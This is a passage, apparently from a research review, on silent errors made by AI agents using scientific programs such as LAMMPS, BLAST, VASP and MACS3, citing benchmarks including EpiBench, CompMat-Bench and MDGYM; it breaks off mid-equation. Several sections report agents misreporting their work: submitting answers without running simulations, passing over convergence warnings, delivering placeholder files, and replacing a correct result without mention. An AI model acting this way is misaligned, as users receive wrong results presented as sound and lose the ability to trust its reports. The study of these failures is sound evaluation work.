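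In a counting program, the strand setting specifies which DNA strand a read must match to be counted. Some laboratory kits preserve strand information, in one direction or the other, and some lose it. If the agent chooses the wrong direction, the program discards nearly every read, finishes normally and leaves an almost empty table, which most people would notice. If the kit lost the information and the agent sets either direction, the program discards about half of the reads. The loss is similar in all the samples, so the comparison between treated and untreated mice is roughly right but less sensitive. The program accepts any of these settings because nothing in a read records which kit the laboratory used. An agent can find the right setting by counting a sample of the reads in both directions.

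### Two options in LAMMPS

Programs accept command options, like units, without checking whether they are right. Park and colleagues measured how often an agent gets these options wrong. They gave a LAMMPS agent three tasks and had it write each script many times from the same instructions. The tasks were to record the mean squared displacement of lithium ions, to record the heat flow in a material to get its thermal conductivity, and to simulate copper atoms landing on a surface.

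The agent that wrote the scripts ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and could search the LAMMPS manual. In the next version, the larger GPT-5 acted as an annotator, marking the relevant parts of each manual page and adding advice for the task. In another version, a critic made up of two more GPT-5 models also reviewed each script before the agent submitted it. The team collected 100 scripts for each version and had GPT-5 check them against a list of pass-or-fail questions. Human experts separately ran and examined 50 scripts, including some from an extra version described below, and agreed with the automatic check on every one. All the scripts had already passed LAMMPS's own syntax check.

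On the lithium task, the agent with only the manual passed 1% of the time. Every failed script applied the com option to the lithium ions alone, the misuse described earlier. The instructions contained a sensible request to stop the liquid as a whole from drifting, since the motion of the whole box would otherwise count as diffusion, and the agent apparently thought the com option was the way to do this. But the centre of a few ions moves because each ion is diffusing, so the option also removes real diffusion, and it removes more if the ions tend to move together.

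In *compute msd for single oxygen atom in metal surface*, an exchange on the LAMMPS mailing list, Cheong asks why the displacement of a single oxygen atom is zero throughout the run. The com option subtracts the motion of the centre of mass, and a single atom is its own centre of mass, so the option removes all of its motion. An expert replied that the option is mainly for simulations of flowing liquids. Cheong had also found that the curve for a group of atoms looked more normal with the option on. The expert thought the curves with and without it were both far too noisy to use, and warned that a graph can look as expected and still be very wrong.

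The pass rate rose to 66% with the annotator. The manual page states that the option works on the selected group, but it doesn't explain what this means for seven ions in a solvent.

In the thermal conductivity task, the most frequent mistake was to leave out the word "virial". The conductivity depends on the heat flux **J**, which LAMMPS calculates as

**J** = (1/V) [ Σ eᵢ**v**ᵢ − Σ **S**ᵢ**v**ᵢ ],

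where V is the volume and eᵢ, **v**ᵢ and **S**ᵢ are the energy, velocity and stress of atom i. The first sum is the energy that atoms carry with them as they move, and the second is the energy that they pass to their neighbours by pushing and pulling. By default, LAMMPS includes a term for the atom's own motion in the stress, and the word "virial" removes it. Without that word, the second sum gains mᵢvᵢ²**v**ᵢ, which is twice the atom's kinetic energy times its velocity. The first sum already contains the kinetic energy once, so the total counts it three times.

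The conductivity comes from the Green–Kubo formula,

κ = V / (3k_BT²) ∫ ⟨**J**(0)·**J**(t)⟩ dt,

which measures how long a random fluctuation in the heat flux lasts. The flux appears twice in it, so the error enters squared. In a thin gas, where nearly all the heat travels as kinetic energy, the flux is three times too large and the conductivity nine times. In a crystal, atoms vibrate around fixed positions and carry little heat by moving, so the error should be much smaller. Whether the missing word is a silent error or a benign one therefore depends on the material. Park and colleagues' experts classed it as silent.

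The pass rate on this task was 42% with the manual alone, 72% with the annotator added, and 95% with the critic added as well. With 100 scripts per condition, the 95% confidence intervals for the first two rates are 33% to 52% and 63% to 80%, so the gain from the annotator is unlikely to be due to chance. The critic compared the script with the manual page and identified the missing word, which the agent then added.

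The 42% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often agents would fail or succeed at this task in a laboratory, for two reasons. First, the team had removed the manual's sample script for thermal conductivity because an agent could have copied it, and that script contains the word "virial". An agent with the intact manual would probably do better. Second, the annotator and the critic were larger models than the one writing the scripts, so part of the improvement may come from the larger models' knowledge rather than from the annotation or the review. Having GPT-5 write the scripts itself would have helped to separate these effects.

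In the copper task, no script passed when the agent had only the manual. The pass rate rose to 19% with the annotator, 34% with the critic and 64% when GPT-5.4, a newer and stronger model, did all the work. The agent's main mistake was choosing an unsuitable region for the new atoms, because the rule about it is on a different manual page from the one that describes regions. This mistake causes a crash, so the agent at least has an error it can try to repair.

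### How often language models get units wrong

There is little direct evidence from chemistry. When Park and colleagues ran the whole lithium calculation 30 times with a single GPT-5 agent, one run failed because of a wrong unit conversion, and the result was so unphysical that they classed the error as loud. One such failure in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 17%.

Older models did much worse when they had to write equations themselves. In *Text2Model*, Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to turn descriptions of chemical reactors into code in Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems, and counted the errors by hand. GPT-4o made 113 unit errors in 26 reactor models, including 50 wrong conversions of input values and 63 equations that mixed units such as joules and calories. Modelica has variable types that carry units, such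 as "Concentration", and the software the team used can check them. GPT-4o mostly declared its variables as plain real numbers, which bypasses the check. A small Llama model that the team had trained on similar examples used the proper types and made 41 unit errors. Both models wrote their code without running it, so an agent that reads error messages should do better if the unit checks are switched on.

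The astronautics study *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, by del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), tested agents that could run their code. The agents had to plan a fleet of spacecraft to mine asteroids, and an official checker tested each plan. After reading more than 600 debugging attempts by an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the team named inconsistent units and coordinate systems as the most critical and widespread source of error. The agent mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds, and often combined units from the problem statement with the different units that a library returned. In one pattern, it passed a distance in astronomical units to a routine that expected kilometres. The routine visibly failed, finding no route, but the agent misread the cause and searched a wider range of launch dates.

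That pattern also applies to chemistry and biology, where agents pass numbers without units between libraries with different conventions. Its frequency is harder to generalize, because the spacecraft agent had to write most of the calculation itself, while a LAMMPS user relies on tested code and mainly has to get the inputs right. The spacecraft task also had a strict checker that stopped every bad plan, but no such checker stops a wrong diffusion coefficient.

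School mathematics is even further from scientific software. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a correct solution to a word problem and asked them to finish it. In some cases the solution switched units partway but remained correct, for example by changing 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds. With the unit switched, average accuracy fell from about 95% to 86%, compared with a fall of 18 points when the given solution contained an arithmetic mistake. Only two of the 13 declines were statistically significant, both in small models (Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini). *Fragile Thoughts* also notes that many of the questions don't specify a unit for the answer, so some answers marked wrong may be correct in seconds. The test resembles the task of an agent that reads a number from a log and has to remember its unit. It provides little evidence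 about whether the agent knows which unit a program uses, and none of these experiments covers the genome positions, counts or strand settings of biology.

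## Settings left at their defaults

Most of a program's settings never appear in an agent's script, so the program uses its default values for them. A default can be unsuitable for the task, and it is harder to spot than a wrong unit, which at least appears in the script as a number someone can check. Specialists misjudge these settings too, as happened with BLAST in biology and integration grids in chemistry.

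### BLAST's limit on matches

BLAST lists the similar sequences it finds, called hits, and its max_target_seqs option limits the length of the list. NCBI's *BLAST® Command Line Applications User Manual* (2008), from the US centre that develops the program, describes the option as the "Number of aligned sequences to keep" and gives a default of 500. Many biologists want only the best hit, so they set the option to 1.

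In 2018, Shah, Nute and colleagues warned in *Misunderstood parameter of NCBI BLAST impacts the correctness of bioinformatics workflows* that setting BLAST's `max_target_seqs` option to 1 doesn't work as a way to keep the best match. They wrote that BLAST returns the first hits it finds that are good enough, not the best ones, so the result depends on the order of the database. They cited a 2016 paper that had used this setting to keep the best match. In Farbod's *Misunderstood parameter of NCBI BLAST*, a thread on the forum Biostars, a reader found the same advice in a textbook, whose author then published a correction online. Language models learn about BLAST from papers and textbooks like these, so an agent may well repeat the mistake.

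Madden, Busby and Ye (2018), in *Reply to the paper*, answered for NCBI that the letter had conflated three issues, including a bug and the way BLAST normally works. The bug came from a shortcut that skipped weak candidates once the list was full. Peter Cock (2019), in *An overly aggressive optimization in BLASTN and MegaBLAST*, ran Shah and colleagues' ten test queries through 15 versions of the program and traced the bug to the March 2013 release. According to the developer's note on the change, the shortcut was added to make up lost speed. NCBI removed it in December 2018, which corrected the results for nine of the ten queries.

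The tenth query failed because of BLAST's normal design. BLAST first scores sequences quickly and then rescores a shortlist more carefully, and max_target_seqs also limits the shortlist. A request for one hit gives a shortlist of ten, and the true best match for this query wasn't on it. A larger limit can cause the same problem. In *BLAST max alignment limits repartee* (2018), Cock searched with a protein from a tardigrade, a microscopic animal. At the default limit, the two best hits were bacterial, with scores of 153, and the next hit, from a parasitic worm, scored 140. With the limit at 100, both bacterial hits disappeared and the worm came first. Sujai Kumar had reported this behaviour in 2015 during a project on whether tardigrades had acquired genes from bacteria, where the origin of the top hit matters a great deal. At the time, NCBI considered the behaviour a feature that needed better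 documentation.

In the letter's examples, the default of 500 was safer than the value users chose, but it isn't always large enough. Fluidinfo's *A BLAST puzzle* describes a DNA match that was missing at the default limit but ranked fifth when the limit was 10,000. *iBLAST*, which describes a program that updates old searches as databases grow, reports that standard BLAST missed 13,171 of 837,942 top hits (1.57%) and attributes the misses to this option. According to NCBI's *BLAST+ Release Notes*, BLAST+ has printed a warning since December 2018, but only if the limit is below five.

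### Integration grids

A density functional theory program approximates the functional's contribution over all of space by summing it at a finite grid of points around each atom. A (75,302) grid has 75 shells around each atom, with 302 points on each shell. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its real energy, but it moves the electrons relative to the grid points and changes the sum slightly.

Bootsma and Wheeler (2019), in *Popular Integration Grids Can Result in Large Errors in DFT-Computed Free Energies*, rotated molecules and repeated the calculations. For a reaction with two possible mirror-image products, the predicted ratio ranged from 62:38 to 99:1 with the (75,302) grid, depending only on the molecules' orientation. For an iridium-catalysed reaction, the relative free energies changed by more than 5 kilocalories per mole. At room temperature, a change of 1.4 kilocalories per mole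 is enough to change a product ratio tenfold.

Such large errors arise because a free energy includes the molecule's vibrations. In the usual formula, a slow vibration of frequency ν contributes about

G ≈ RT ln(hν / k_BT),

where R is the gas constant, T the temperature, h Planck's constant and k_B Boltzmann's constant. If grid noise shifts a vibration from 20 to 40 cm⁻¹, its contribution rises by RT ln 2, or 0.4 kilocalories per mole. The same shift in a fast bond vibration at 3,000 cm⁻¹ changes the free energy by only about 0.03. A flexible molecule has several slow vibrations, so the errors can add up.

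Bootsma and Wheeler recommend a denser grid. Gaussian, one of the most widely used quantum chemistry programs, had already raised its default from (75,302), meaning 75 shells of 302 points per atom, to (99,590) in its 2016 version. Many chemists also treat every vibration below 100 cm⁻¹ as if it were at 100 cm⁻¹. This suppresses most of the noise even on a coarse grid, so the vibration formula is arguably as much a cause of the problem as the grid. But a chemist has to know about the problem to apply either remedy, and PySCF's default grid for a carbon atom is still (75,302).

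### What a default encodes

Developers choose a default before they know what the user will calculate, so they choose for the common case. By default, for example, VASP adds no correction for the weak van der Waals attraction between molecules or layers, because stronger forces hold most crystals together. Other defaults save time. *New web BLAST default parameters and search limits are now in place* announced in 2020 that NCBI was lowering the default E-value threshold on its website to 0.05 to improve performance. The E-value is the number of equally good matches to expect by chance. The command-line program's default threshold is 10, so two people who search with default settings can get different lists of matches.

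A default may also stay in place because changing it would make new results differ from old ones. Gaussian 16 has an option that restores the previous version's defaults, for users who need to match earlier work. Without it, the same script gives slightly different energies in the two versions if it doesn't specify a grid.

Leaving a default in place is a choice, but usually no one records it. If an agent never mentions a setting, a reader of its trajectory can't tell whether it considered the setting and kept the default or didn't know the setting existed. Some programs, including VASP, print the effective settings in their output, but a researcher who copies only the final energy loses that information.

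### EpiBench

*EpiBench* (Muralidharan, Baskar and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents make such choices in epigenomics, the study of the chemical marks and proteins on DNA that help to control genes. Of its 106 tasks, 47 use CUT&Tag or CUT&RUN data and 10 use ChIP-seq data, all of which show where particular proteins sit on DNA. Another 24 use ATAC-seq, which finds stretches of DNA that are open to other molecules, and 25 use data on DNA methylation, a chemical mark on the letter C.

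Each task gives the agent real files from just before a particular analysis step. The prompt usually asks for a result without naming the method, and a program checks every field of the structured answer. The team removed tasks that agents could solve from general knowledge without the data. It ran 16 combinations of model and harness three times on each task, for a total of 5,088 runs.

No combination of model and harness passed half of its attempts. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 45.0% in the Pi harness (95% confidence interval 36.3% to 53.7%) and 39.9% in OpenAI's Codex harness. Claude Opus 4.8 Max and GPT-5.4, both in Pi, each passed 39.0%, and Grok 4.3 had the lowest score, at 12.6%. The confidence intervals of the leading systems overlap, so their order isn't reliable. The best system solved 36 tasks in all three attempts, 22 in one or two, and 48 in none. Across all systems, ATAC-seq tasks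 had the lowest pass rate, at 22.8%, compared with 31% to 34% for other types of data, though the types also differ in their mix of tasks.

Agents got 68.2% of the individual answer fields right but only 31.0% of the whole answers. Muralidharan and colleagues correctly infer from this that many failed answers contained correct parts, but much of the gap comes from requiring every field to be right. Answers average about five fields. If each field had an independent 68.2% chance of being right, only about 13% of answers with five fields or so would pass. The actual rate is higher because errors tend to occur together, as they would if one early choice affected several fields.

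The team also reviewed 25 tasks by hand and found that agents often followed a generic procedure when the data required a different one. Three of its examples involve the choice of alignment mode, input format and unit of counting.

By default, Bowtie2 aligns each sequencing read from end to end, so it can lose reads whose ends don't match the genome. This can happen when a DNA fragment is shorter than the read and the machine reads on into the adapter, an artificial sequence that the laboratory attaches. Bowtie2's local mode ignores such ends. In a CUT&RUN experiment, the laboratory can add the same small amount of foreign DNA to every sample so that the samples can be compared. The analyst aligns reads to the foreign genome, and if one sample yields twice as many foreign reads as another, halves its signal. In EpiBench's task, end-to-end alignment recovered fewer foreign reads and distorted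 this normalisation.

Suppose two samples each contain 10,000 foreign reads, and end-to-end alignment finds 8,000 in one and 4,000 in the other. The correction then doubles the second sample's signal relative to the first, and the agent reports a difference that doesn't exist. If both samples had lost the same share, the comparison would be unaffected. The default would also work well for reads too short to reach the adapter.

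**MACS3's input format.** ATAC-seq uses the enzyme Tn5, which cuts DNA where it is open and attaches adapters at the cuts, so each end of a sequenced fragment marks a place where the DNA was open. The middle may not have been open, because a long fragment can span DNA wrapped tightly around proteins. If the agent gives MACS3 the paired reads with the setting BAMPE, the program counts the whole fragment as signal, while EpiBench's intended method counts only the insertion sites. In the EpiBench task, using BAMPE moved the peaks and changed later results, such as which protein-binding patterns appeared in the peaks. BAMPE isn't MACS3's default, so the user has to select it. The agent seems to have carried over a habit from ChIP-seq, where counting the whole fragment makes sense because the protein could have been anywhere along it.

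**Counting CpG sites.** In mammals, methylation occurs mostly where a C is followed by a G. The opposite strand also reads C then G at that position, so each CpG site has two Cs, one on each strand. Bismark, the program that produced EpiBench's methylation files, gives each C its own row. If six reads cover each C, the site has 12 reads. An agent that treats the rows as separate sites gets two sites with six reads each, and discards both if the analysis requires ten reads per site. With a lower threshold, it counts the same site twice. Because the two strands usually have the same methylation, a test for differences between groups would then treat repeated evidence as independent.

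In the reviewed GPT-5.5 runs on CUT&Tag, CUT&RUN and methylation data, the agent computed the right result in seven tasks but submitted a different one. In four of them, the agent's output showed the correct answer before the agent replaced it with the result of a more familiar procedure or with what biologists would generally expect. A user who received only the final answer would not know that the agent had found a better one. Muralidharan and colleagues don't report whether the agent mentioned the discarded result, so it isn't clear how many of these errors were silent in the sense used here.

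### CompMat-Bench

An agent working with a simulation program has more settings to overlook. In *CompMat-Bench*, Zhang, Felix and colleagues (2026) built 94 tasks from 15 published studies in computational materials science, using 12 scientific programs. They ran the computationally demanding simulations in advance. In 30 tasks, the agent only prepares input files, which a program checks against fixed rules. In 29, it analyses the results of finished simulations, and in the other 35 it runs a light calculation itself. The input checks are based on the settings the simulation program would actually use, so leaving a setting out counts as choosing its default.

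Zhang and colleagues also varied the difficulty. In 52 tasks, they could remove advice about the method from the prompt. They joined tasks into eight workflows, in which the agent has up to five hours and must run everything itself. Seven models attempted each workflow three times with full guidance and three times with reduced guidance.

With full guidance, the nine models passed between 62.8% and 97.9% of the single tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, failing only two. Gemini 4 Carbon scored lowest, mostly because it was slow. It didn't finish 34 tasks within the one-hour limit, and when it had 2.5 hours for those tasks, it passed 86 of all 94, or 91%. Reduced guidance made little difference to the stronger models on single tasks. On workflows, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each passed all 24 runs with full guidance and 21 with reduced guidance, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 22 to 18 and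 Gemini 3.8 Flash from 19 to 13.

Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at four agents built on three models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in two harnesses. The agents had the most trouble preparing inputs, passing 37% to 77% of those tasks. The three stronger agents passed at least 96% of the other tasks. On 14 tasks, at least two of the four agents failed, and on six of those they made the same mistake.

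| Calculation | What the agents did | What the task needed | Agents with this error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMMPS, two-layer sheet of WS₂ and WSe₂ | Gave two element names | One name for each of six atom types | All four |
| VASP, the same material | Set no van der Waals correction | A correction, since this attraction holds the layers together | All four |
| VASP, V₂CoAl alloy | Left LASPH unset | LASPH switched on | DeepSeek, Gemini |
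| VASP, chromium nitride | Left LASPH unset | LASPH switched on | DeepSeek, Gemini |
| VASP and Wannier90, chromium nitride | Used the endings .up and .dn in file names | The endings that VASP writes, .1 and .2 | DeepSeek, both GPT agents |
| VAMPIRE, chromium nitride | Didn't assign the atoms to separate magnetic groups | A separate category for each group | DeepSeek, both GPT agents |

VASP applies no van der Waals correction by default, which can cause a silent error in layered materials. Common functionals leave out most of the weak attraction between layers. VASP can still move the atoms until the forces on them are nearly zero and report a converged structure, but the layers will be too far apart, and the agent will then calculate electronic properties for the wrong structure. The same default would be reasonable for bulk silicon.

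The effect of omitting LASPH is harder to judge. VASP surrounds each atom with a sphere and treats the electrons inside it separately. By default, it averages part of the functional's contribution over all directions there, and LASPH adds the part that depends on direction. Metals such as vanadium, cobalt and chromium have electrons concentrated in particular directions, so the averaging omits some of their contribution. The benchmark checked only the input file, so it did not measure how much the omission changed the energy. In some cases, the change may be too small to matter.

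The LAMMPS mistake was an incomplete input line, not a setting left at its default. Each layer has three types of atom, and the line that describes the force between the layers needs an element name for all six. The manual doesn't state this rule, and its example has two types, so the agents wrote two names. Zhang and colleagues ran the task five times with each of the three models, and all 15 runs gave the same wrong line. The task didn't require running the script, although LAMMPS was apparently installed and a short test might have revealed the problem. In ordinary use the mistake should produce an error message, unlike a missing van der Waals correction.

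### When several models agree

A user might guard against such errors by asking two different models the same question and trusting the answer if they agree. This works well when the agents make different mistakes, because they then rarely arrive at the same number. Defaults weaken the method, since two agents that overlook the same setting get the same value from the program.

If two agents each handle a setting properly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both get it right in 64% of cases and both overlook it in 4%. They agree equally closely in both situations, so an answer they agree on is right in 64 out of 68 cases, or 94%. If they always overlook the setting in the same tasks, they agree every time and are right 80% of the time, so the second agent adds nothing.

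CompMat-Bench's shared errors suggest that real agents fall somewhere between these cases. Zhang and colleagues think the models lack the same practical knowledge, which users gain through experience and the manuals don't state. The models also had identical manuals, so a misleading example could affect all of them. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in a second harness hardly helped, as both agents made the same four shared errors. A stronger model may help more. GPT-6.2 Astra failed only two of the 94 tasks, so it must have passed at least four of the six in the table.

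Agreement between two agents makes random slips less likely, but it can't replace a check on the settings, particularly when both started from the same program, manual and example.

### When a default is wrong

Most defaults are sound. Developers have usually tested them, and sharing them makes results from different laboratories easier to compare. An agent that changes settings without a good reason can do more harm than one that leaves them alone. The biologists who set max_target_seqs to 1 would have been better off with the default of 500. Park and colleagues found one LAMMPS error in which the missing word "virial" left an unsuitable default in place, and another in which the com option changed a default that was right for lithium diffusion.

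A benchmark can also mark a reasonable choice as wrong. Biologists often use BAMPE with ATAC-seq data when they want only a rough map of open regions, and an agent trained on their scripts will do the same. EpiBench's developers removed tasks in which reasonable methods gave incompatible answers, but they acknowledge that their graders don't capture every valid analysis. Zhang and colleagues found and fixed rules that had rejected correct answers, and warn that others may remain. A failed task is therefore weak evidence against a default if the grader only compared the setting with a reference and nobody measured how the setting affected the result.

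Repeating the calculation with a different setting gives stronger evidence. If a denser grid or a higher plane-wave cutoff changes the answer by more than the user can accept, the default was too coarse for that question. Otherwise the default was good enough, even if an expert would have chosen another value. The denser grid needn't be perfect, because the test only checks whether the result has stopped changing.

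Some results should stay the same when a setting changes. Rotating a molecule shouldn't change its free energy, and asking BLAST for a shorter list shouldn't change the best hit. If the result does change, something is wrong, and the user can find this out with one more run and without knowing the correct answer. An unchanged result doesn't show that the settings are right, since a calculation without a van der Waals correction gives the same wrong structure whichever way the user turns the molecule.

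For settings like that correction, no single value is the most accurate for every material, so the agent has to compare the default's assumptions with the task. If the material is described as two weakly bound layers, the agent can rule out a method that omits the force between them, and an experimental measurement of the distance between the layers would confirm this. In the Bowtie2 case, the agent can align a sample of the foreign reads in both modes and look at the ends of those that only local mode recovers. If the ends match the adapter, the default was discarding good reads.

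All these checks require the agent to know that the setting exists. An agent that doesn't know about LASPH can still read the list of effective settings that VASP prints and look up the ones it never set.

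## Ignored warnings and failed calculations reported as results

Many failed calculations leave a warning in the output, unlike a missing van der Waals correction. These failures become silent errors when the agent gives the user the result without mentioning the warning.

### Four questions for a finished run

A run has to pass four checks in order. The program must exit cleanly, the iteration must converge, the result must be physically or statistically possible, and it must answer the user's question. There is no point in checking whether an energy converged if the program crashed, and passing one check is little evidence that the run will pass the next.

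| Question | A sign of failure in chemistry | A sign of failure in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Clean exit? | ORCA's output lacks its closing line about normal termination | The file of aligned reads is truncated |
| Converged? | The self-consistent field iteration hit its limit | DESeq2 reports genes whose fit did not converge |
| Possible? | The average temperature is far from the thermostat's target | Only a few per cent of the reads align |
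| Answers the question? | A supposedly stable molecule has an imaginary frequency | The result table is empty because two files name the chromosomes differently |

An exit code of zero is weak evidence that a chain of programs succeeded. In Bash, the usual command shell on Linux, a chain by default returns the exit code of its last program. If an aligner feeding a sorting program runs out of memory halfway, the sorter writes a well-formed file of the reads it received and returns zero. Bowtie2 writes an entry for every read, aligned or not, so comparing the number of reads in the input and output would reveal the loss.

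PySCF stops after 50 iterations by default. If the energy hasn't settled by then, PySCF prints that the calculation did not converge and, on the next line, the last energy it reached. Similarly, DESeq2 prints how many genes failed to converge but still gives each of them a row in the results.

**Possibility.** A thermostat doesn't hold the temperature of a simulated liquid exactly constant. In a box of N atoms it fluctuates by about

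σ = T √(2/3N),

which for 1,000 atoms at 300 K is 8 K. One line of the log at 308 K is therefore normal, but an average of 308 K over 100 independent readings is not, because averaging reduces the expected scatter to less than 1 K. An agent that reads only the last line can't tell the two apart. In biology, Bowtie2 prints the share of reads it aligned. If that is 6% where similar experiments give 90%, the agent may have used the wrong species' genome, or the sample may be contaminated. DESeq2's scaling then hides the loss, and the final table looks like any other.

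To find a stable structure, a chemistry program moves the atoms until the forces on them vanish. Forces also vanish at a saddle point, where the energy falls along one direction, as the ground does at the top of a mountain pass. The vibrational frequencies show which of the two the program has found. A frequency is proportional to √(k/m), where k is the curvature of the energy and m the moving mass, so a negative k gives an imaginary frequency. Most programs print it as a negative number and leave that vibration out of the free energy. If the true structure has a slow vibration of 50 cm⁻¹ in its place, the error is about 0.8 kilocalories per mole by the formula given earlier for slow vibrations, enough to change a predicted product ratio fourfold. A chemist calculating a reaction barrier is looking for a saddle point, so in that case exactly one imaginary frequency is a good sign.

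An empty table is ambiguous in the same way. If an agent looks for binding sites inside genes and finds none, the protein may bind elsewhere, or the input files may use different names for the same chromosomes. In the second case, reporting "no sites in genes" presents a formatting problem as a biological finding.

An agent can also suppress an error while trying to fix it. By default, LAMMPS stops when atoms vanish from the simulation, but one option makes it continue without them. GROMACS does not prepare a run that triggers too many warnings, but the user can raise the limit. Both options have legitimate uses, and the LAMMPS one is useful, for example, when atoms are meant to evaporate from a surface.

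### When the program stops

Agents can often fix a crash. Zhang and colleagues classified the failures of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on their materials science tasks. On single tasks, 18 failures came from wrong use of the software, such as an input file that the program can't read, and all 18 occurred where the agent wrote input files without running them. In workflows, where the agent ran every program itself, none of the 50 failures had this cause. Scientific errors, meaning a wrong physical choice or a right one carried out wrongly, caused 38 of them, and in 11 of the other 12 DeepSeek ran out of time. Error messages let the agents correct their wrong use of the software, but most of the remaining mistakes didn't stop the program from finishing.

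Unless an agent runs the program, a benchmark can't show whether the agent ignores warnings or reports failed calculations as results. MDArena is a 2026 benchmark of molecular dynamics workflows by Anand and colleagues. According to Zhang and colleagues, it tests the stages before and after the simulation because the runs themselves are random and have no known answer.

The agents in Kumar and colleagues' MDGYM did run their simulations, and they repaired far less. The benchmark's 169 LAMMPS and GROMACS problems require 303 quantities in total. Easy problems require values that the program prints almost directly, such as temperature or pressure. Medium problems need more processing, such as counting hydrogen bonds. Hard problems, such as finding a diffusion coefficient, need a special protocol or a fitted curve. The curators changed the material, ensemble or loading in every example they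 borrowed, so no agent could succeed by running a published script unchanged.

In April and May 2026, the team tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, and the open-source harness OpenHands with two open models, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-20b. The last column of the table is derived from the two before it.

| Agent and difficulty | Ran a simulation | Wrote an answer | Fully correct | Share of answers that were wrong |
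|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, easy | 84% | 33% | 21% | 36% |
| Codex, easy | 98% | 37% | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder, easy | 23% | 58% | 2% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b, easy | 47% | 16% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Code, hard | 68% | 25% | 4% | 84% |
| Codex, hard | 60% | 24% | 4% | 83% |

Most runs by Claude Code and Codex visibly failed, ending without an answer. Many of their GROMACS runs broke down early. Codex got 55 simulations started, but only 15 reached the production run, the stage from which the agent takes its measurements. The most common cause of GROMACS errors was a mismatch between the file that lists the atoms and the one that describes their bonds.

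The last column matters more to a user. When Claude Code or Codex delivered an answer to a hard problem, it was wrong about five times in six. Some of these answers may fall just outside the 5% tolerance, or contain one wrong quantity among several right ones, so not all of them would be badly misleading. The time limit allowed only about three full attempts, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge may have disadvantaged agents that plan for longer, and the models were not the strongest of their time. Stronger models could plausibly show the same pattern, though, since a harder measurement gives an agent more ways to finish with a wrong number.

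### Numbers without a simulation

Kumar and colleagues used simple rules to sort the failed runs into five types, and one run could belong to several. Three types are easy to notice: malformed scripts, calls to commands that don't exist on the machine, and giving up before the time ran out. In the other two, the agent reports a wrong number. A run counts as a "fabricated answer" if the agent wrote an answer file but left no simulation output, or if the simulation log contains error lines. It counts as "incorrect post-processing" if the agent wrote an answer, the log shows no errors and the answer is wrong.

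Fabrication made up 46% of Qwen3-Coder's errors. In the table above, it ran simulations in 23% of easy problems but wrote answers in 58%, so it must have answered at least 35% of them without simulating anything. Giving up accounted for 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors. The two models' success rates are almost equal, at 2% and 0%, but a researcher would have received a wrong answer from Qwen3-Coder in more than half of the easy problems and from gpt-oss-20b in 16%.

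However, the rule for fabrication covers more than invented results. An agent that reports the last energy from a crashed run has reported a failed calculation, but the number does come from the run's trajectory. Even an agent that repaired the crash and got a sound result might fall under the rule if old error lines stayed in the log. The rule for post-processing is also too broad. Kumar and colleagues describe this type as a wrong analysis of a valid simulation, but a time step of 3 femtoseconds also produces a clean log and a wrong answer. Their percentages therefore can't separate errors in the settings from errors in the analysis.

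Some made-up results would pass. Average temperature is the most common quantity in MDGYM, appearing in 87 problems. If the thermostat is set to 300 K, an agent can copy that number from the task and be within 5% of the correct answer without running anything. Kumar and colleagues looked for such guesses by hand and marked them as failures.

Agents that work through a screen also fail either by giving no answer or by giving a wrong one. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), 12 models operated scientific programs with mouse, keyboard and command line on 146 tasks, from drawing molecules to measuring tumours in microscope images. Of 1,530 runs, 402 earned full credit, 667 ended without the required file, 400 produced a file with wrong contents and 33 produced an invalid file. About half of the files that agents delivered had wrong contents. The weaker models mostly ran out of steps. The strongest four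 produced no file in only 1% to 25% of their runs, so when they fail, the user is more likely to get something that looks like a result.

In 84 runs the output file was only a placeholder, and 78 of these came from GPT models, nearly all on chemistry tasks. These models typically wrote an empty skeleton first and ran out of budget before filling it in. Writing the file early is a sensible precaution against a time limit, but a harness that checks only whether the file exists would accept the placeholder.

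### The chromium nitride workflow

In chromium nitride, the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions, and a disturbance can travel through them as a wave. In one workflow in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the agent has to calculate the energies of these waves. It first runs a density functional theory calculation with VASP. Wannier90 then converts the electrons' wave functions into Wannier functions, each concentrated around a few atoms. TB2J uses these to calculate four exchange constants, which describe how strongly neighbouring moments are coupled, and the agent computes the wave energies from the constants.

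The method depends on compact Wannier functions. If one spreads over several atoms, it no longer belongs to a particular moment, and a coupling between moments becomes meaningless. Wannier90 therefore prints the spread of the functions, in square ångströms. It must also separate the relevant electron states from others at similar energies, using an iterative procedure that can fail to converge.

In nine of the fifteen failed runs of this workflow, the agent chose unsuitable settings for Wannier90. Either the separation did not converge or the spread was between 105 and 215 Å², compared with 25 to 28 Å² in the successful runs. The resulting exchange constants were off by up to 116%, enough to more than double a constant or reverse its sign. The agent's Wannier90 output showed the problem in all nine runs, but the agent went on to the exchange calculation without changing the settings.

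An agent can recognise a failure to converge without expertise in magnetism. A spread of 105 Å² is harder to judge, because the agent did not have the successful runs for comparison. But Wannier90 works by minimising the spread, so even without a reference answer, an agent could have tried other settings for the same set of functions and checked whether the spread fell.

### When the agent's own check approves

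Sometimes the agent examines an anomaly but still concludes that the result is right. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, call this "confident misvalidation". They followed a researcher with a background in electrical engineering but not fluid dynamics who built a simulation of graphene growing on copper from methane gas. The researcher used MOOSE, an open-source program that solves coupled equations for heat, flow and chemistry, and worked with GPT models in Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. With each assistant, the researcher built the simulation in six stages, once with instructions drawn from the literature and once without.

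The clearest case came from Claude with the literature instructions. If θ is the share of the copper that graphene already covers, it changes as

dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch) / Γ,

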